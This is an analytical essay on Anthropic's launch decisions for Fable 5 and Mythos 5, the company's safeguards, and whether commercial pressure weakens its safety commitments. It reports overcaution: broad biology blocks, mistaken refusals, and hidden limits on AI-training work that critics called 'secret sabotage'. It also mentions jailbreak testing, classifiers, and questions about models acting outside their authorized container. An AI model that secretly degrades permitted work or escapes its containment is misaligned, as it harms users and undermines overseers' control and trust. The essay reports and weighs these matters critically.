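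The biology rules were much broader than those on Opus 4, because Anthropic was no longer sure that a narrow set of blocks was enough. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. In the test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, beat specialized protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

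Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to the older model. That average doesn't show how often the most affected users got the older model. A biologist could get it for most of a day's work, while a programmer might never see it. Anthropic's answer was a trusted access program that would give a small number of vetted researchers the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards. A similar program would cover cybersecurity, but Penn told Axios there was no clear timeline for expanding access to Mythos 5.

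Business customers also had to accept a new rule that Anthropic would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that came through another company's platform. Anthropic said it needed the records to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train on them.

Anthropic admitted that one safeguard was a mistake. It had limited Fable's help with building advanced AI models, including work on training pipelines and chip designs, without making the limits visible. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologized two days after the launch, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Krieger had told Decoder in 2024 that Anthropic published its system prompts "in the spirit of transparency". A hidden limit is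 worse for customers than a refusal because they may blame their own work for poor results.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. For the two months before that, scientists had faced many blocks that the company later decided it could do without.

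Krieger's interview with Every covered Fable's long unattended tasks, its price and how engineers check its work. Neither he nor the host brought up the classifiers or the fallback. He talked about switching between models for speed, recalling that he had felt embarrassed to ask Fable a question about the NBA Finals and changed to the smaller Sonnet. He hoped people would not have to think much about such choices and suggested that each app could remember a preferred model. Penn, not Krieger, defended the safety side of the launch to reporters.

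### When a launch date is at stake

Krieger picked the two examples of delays he gave on Decoder, and neither involved a major model, so they don't show what Anthropic would do if a test went badly a week before a flagship launch. The Opus 4 release doesn't show this either, because the company had prepared the stronger protections in advance. In the 2026 interview with Every, Krieger said Labs was "learning to launch earlier" and had built the first version of Cowork, an agent for office work, in ten days. The reason he gave for caution was that business customers expected a certain standard. He didn't say what safety checks the ten days had included.

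Fable 5 comes closest to a test of safety review under commercial pressure. Nolan noted that it launched just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing, although nothing in her report shows that the filing set the date. On biology, Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The safeguards were still crude, and Anthropic chose to give customers a more restricted product rather than delay the release.

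This way of launching quickly is cautious if the safeguards hold. Anthropic reported that outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. In another test, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but the testers did not try to evade the classifiers. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window".

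Anthropic released the model anyway. It said preventing every such jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. The institute's result is the best reason to wonder whether the testing was rushed. Anthropic disclosed the result but did not say how long the institute had for testing or why the time was short.

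## Does commercial competition undercut the safety mission, and what is Krieger's answer?

Competition appears to have weakened at least two of Anthropic's safety rules. In February 2026 the company gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and in August it relaxed a data rule that it had defended as a protection against misuse. Krieger seems to have answered the charge only in pieces, across interviews from 2024 to 2026. His answer explains well why someone worried about AI might choose to work at Anthropic, but it explains less well what would make the company keep a rule that put it at a competitive disadvantage.

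### The charge

The most careful version of this criticism comes from Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee who joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. About three months after leaving, Zarkesh (2026) published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh accuses nobody of bad faith in it, and believes that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world.

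Zarkesh thinks the trouble starts with that sincerity. If you believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. A safety rule that might let a rival overtake it then seems dangerous to the world as well as to the business, and compromising on the rule gets easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

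Zarkesh sees this in the company's history. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to believe it was desirable to push toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers models to copy, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google.

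The same reasoning affects how employees see other companies. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by distrusting whoever would otherwise lead, so a kinder view of OpenAI makes Anthropic's work harder to defend. Zarkesh admits to having personally felt this and underestimated it until after leaving.

Zarkesh describes a mood and doesn't mention any meeting where someone traded safety for speed. Other people who left have said similar things. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his equity to leave in September 2026, told Axios that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Mrinank Sharma, who had led work on safeguards, wrote in his farewell letter in February that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Global News.

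Technology analyst Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, reached a related conclusion from outside the company. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. He found the economic motive easy to understand. The leading labs have lost tens of billions of dollars on models that open-source developers soon imitate, so they badly need customers who stay.

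Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, is harsher. She says Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes since its first policy and neglected ordinary harms from current chatbots, and she calls its safety reputation a "veneer" that it used for marketing. Evidence that Anthropic means what it says would count against Khlaaf's criticism but wouldn't address Zarkesh's, because Zarkesh already accepts that Anthropic is sincere.

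### "Nudge things towards going well"

Krieger starts from the premise that advanced AI will arrive whether or not he works on it. He told Lenny's Podcast in 2025 that after watching the models improve in early 2024, he looked at his children and concluded that they would grow up with AI. "It's unavoidable," he said, so he asked where he could best spend his time to "nudge things towards going well". He called this his strongest reason for joining Anthropic.

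This holds up as a reason for taking a job, since one product executive turning it down would not have stopped AI. It works less well as a defense of the company, because the charge concerns speed. Even if AI is inevitable, a company at the frontier can affect whether it arrives in five years or fifteen. By November 2026, as Zarkesh noted, several labs were publicly asking to slow the frontier down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no one can control the pace.

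Krieger seems to have felt some of this. He told the podcast that he once had two browser tabs open, one with his product strategy and the other with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build AI that improves itself. He remembered thinking, "Wait, am I the character in the story?" When the host asked how to avoid the frightening outcome, Krieger said people needed a shared idea of what "going well" would look like and ways to tell whether it was happening. He gave no measure of his own, so it's unclear what would convince him that the nudging had failed.

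In the fall of 2025, Krieger told Daniela Amodei that he wanted to leave and start a new company, according to *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, an interview by the journalist Alex Heath in Sources. He said his job had drifted away from what he was good at as the product organization grew to several hundred people, but he stayed to run Labs.

### The mission and the company

Krieger's best-known evidence that Anthropic puts safety first is a remark by a very early employee. He told Decoder in 2024 that, at the second all-hands meeting after he joined, this employee said it would be a good outcome if the mission succeeded and the company failed. Krieger thought nobody would say this at other companies, and certainly not at Instagram.

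The remark reflects the culture in mid-2024, when Anthropic had around 700 employees and much less to lose. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026 and passed $65 billion in July. Selling stock to the public adds owners who may not share the early employee's preference.

Anthropic has since made some sacrifices. Amodei said in a June 2026 interview that holding back Mythos had caused the company a definite commercial loss, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). Zarkesh also credits the company with delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The delay and the reassignments are stronger evidence than the all-hands remark because they come from a critic and involve giving something up.

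But the remark depends on people being able to tell when the mission and the company conflict, and Zarkesh complains that they can't. Someone who believes the mission depends on Anthropic's lead will see falling behind as a setback for the mission, and could sincerely applaud the early employee while voting every time to stay ahead.

Krieger's comments on Mythos show how commercial and safety aims blend. In May 2026, about a month before the public release, Heath raised the idea that Anthropic was deliberately holding the model back for safety. Krieger told Sources that the company believed it should be able to release such a model safely, "and the fact that we haven't yet is bad." He did specify a safe release, and a company that develops good safeguards should want to use them. Still, he described the wait as a failing to correct rather than as the policy working as intended.

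### Competing for businesses

Krieger spoke at HumanX, an AI conference, on 10 March 2025. According to The Verge's *Anthropic's plan to win the AI race*, he said he hoped Claude would reach as many people as possible, but that for Anthropic's ambitions "the critical path isn't through mass-market consumer adoption right now".

People sometimes read Anthropic's focus on selling to businesses as a safety argument, since a company that doesn't need a billion users has less reason to make its product addictive. Amodei made that argument in the interview Huxiu summarized, saying that selling to businesses fits safety values better because it avoids a contest over addictive and low-quality content. Krieger presented the focus at HumanX as a choice of strategy, saying that Anthropic wanted to help people get work done and was less interested in entertainment.

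The choice removes one kind of pressure, but the alternative he described begins with continuing "to build and train the best models in the world". That commits Anthropic to staying at the frontier, which is the source of the harm according to the charge. Business customers can also push a company to hurry. Krieger said that the work on Amazon's Alexa had compressed about a year of optimization into three to six months, and that he loved customers who set "super ambitious deadlines".

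Anthropic also competes with some of its customers. Before launching its coding tool, Claude Code, Krieger called the chief executive of Cursor, a coding product that ran on Claude, to warn him. He considered the two products complementary. A year later he left the board of the design company Figma after Anthropic launched Claude Design, a tool for making mockups, and Figma's shares fell. He told Sources that it would be "a tragedy" for Anthropic to be the only product in any field. These courtesies between competitors do little to slow any of them down.

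At HumanX, Krieger also said that Anthropic put more weight on safety than OpenAI did, though this showed "a little bit less" in product, his own side of the company, than in research. He was pleased that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 45% fewer requests than its predecessor. Fewer refusals needn't mean less safety, because many refusals are mistakes, but customers notice a mistaken refusal much sooner than they notice a danger the model missed.

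The clearest case of business pressure on a safety rule is the 30-day retention of traffic on Mythos-class models. Customers objected strongly, and Anthropic walked the policy back when it released Fable 5.1 in August 2026. Stratechery attributed the change to the need to make money, and Zarkesh lists it among the safety policies that gave way to competition. The original rule may have been a bad one, since a bank or a hospital has good reasons not to want its traffic stored. Even so, the pressure came from the market that was supposed to be more compatible with safety.

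### The race to the top

Krieger doesn't explain how Anthropic would affect its rivals. Amodei claims that a responsible company at the frontier raises the standards of the others, which he calls the "race to the top". In June 2026, according to Huxiu, he restated the idea, saying that trustworthy developers should set standards together and press untrustworthy ones to follow. Krieger's talk of nudging is compatible with this view but much more modest, and it doesn't show that he shares it.

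The claim has some support. Zarkesh agrees that Anthropic set important precedents for safety and transparency, published valuable research and worked with politicians on regulation. But rivals can copy a company's speed as well as its safeguards, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's progress pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. The two effects are hard to compare.

OpenAI, the rival that Anthropic trusts least, recently set a good example by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs normally guard these figures closely. Zarkesh called the move "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate, but acknowledged that OpenAI might favor a slowdown based on this measure for competitive reasons. If other labs can also lead on safety, the case for Anthropic staying in front is weaker.

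### Version 3.0 of the policy

Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The 2025 version could force the company to stop if it lacked adequate protections for a model. According to Zarkesh, the new version removed the commitment to pause progress unilaterally under certain conditions.

The case for the change starts with what happens if one company pauses while its rivals carry on. The world gets the same dangerous models a little later, from developers who may take less care, and the company that paused loses its influence. Anthropic had already accepted part of this reasoning in the 2025 footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

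Khlaaf read the change as "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute. That is probably too simple, because Anthropic held back Mythos less than two months later and lost money by doing so. Zarkesh's reading fits the events better. A promise to stop even if rivals continue only matters when stopping hurts the company, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as stopping became more harmful to its business. The argument about rivals may be correct, but any lab could use it to excuse itself from any unilateral rule.

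Krieger had moved to Labs six weeks before the new version appeared. He later spoke to Sources and Every about Mythos and Fable, but he does not discuss the lost commitment in either published account. The loss still bears directly on his position, because in 2024 he had cited the time set aside for the policy as proof that safety was "why this company exists", and the policy's strongest provision was the one that could stop a launch.

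### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that the US government had issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported.

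The directive reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported it to the government. What happened next is in dispute. Lawfare wrote that the government passed the concerns on to Anthropic, which "blew them off". It also cited an official who had told Axios that the administration tried to get Anthropic to delay the release, but the company declined.

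Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In a statement that Thompson quoted, the company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Big Technology (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also argued that the recall made no technical sense.

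Anthropic later restored both models. Thompson raised the awkward question of why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos is so dangerous, and why it would fight a government that is doing what Anthropic says it wants. One fair reply is that a company can want regulation and still object to an unexplained order. The official's account, if accurate, is more damaging, because it means Anthropic had a chance to wait at the government's request and instead preferred its own judgment about a product it was eager to sell.

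Krieger spoke at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club on 18 June, six days after the shutdown, with Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology and Lauren Goode of Wired. He insisted that Anthropic's safety warnings were material rather than marketing, as the Big Technology Podcast's episode description worded it. He also described giving Fable a night's work before bed and finding that it had finished in an hour.

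The suspicion Krieger was answering is widespread. Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that suit them. According to a Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), about five in every 1,000 words published by Anthropic or Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for its main rival, OpenAI, and Sam Altman.

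Some technologists blamed those warnings for the ban. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, made a similar point at the same event, saying that people get scared if you publish a story about a model breaking out of its containment (*Big Technology AI Summit (full)*, 2026). If he's right, the warnings helped make Anthropic lose its two best products within days of launch. That would make them poor marketing, which supports Krieger. But a warning can be sincere and still impress customers, and Zarkesh never disputed that the warnings were sincere.

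### What outsiders can check

Some of these claims can be checked against Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026. Fortune (2026) had pointed out in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI would have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. The passages to compare with Krieger's interviews are those on whether safety work may delay a product and what the company would do then. A warning about such delays would carry legal weight that a podcast doesn't, but it would be weak evidence of how the company behaves, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

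Requests from politicians have produced less. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Amodei in August 2026 about cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized container.

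People working inside the company may learn more. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks, although, unlike a bank, it invited them voluntarily. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Zarkesh considers the arrangement a real sacrifice, but expects that even with evaluators, labs will face ambiguities and judgment calls and will have to trust their competitors to keep to the spirit of an agreement.
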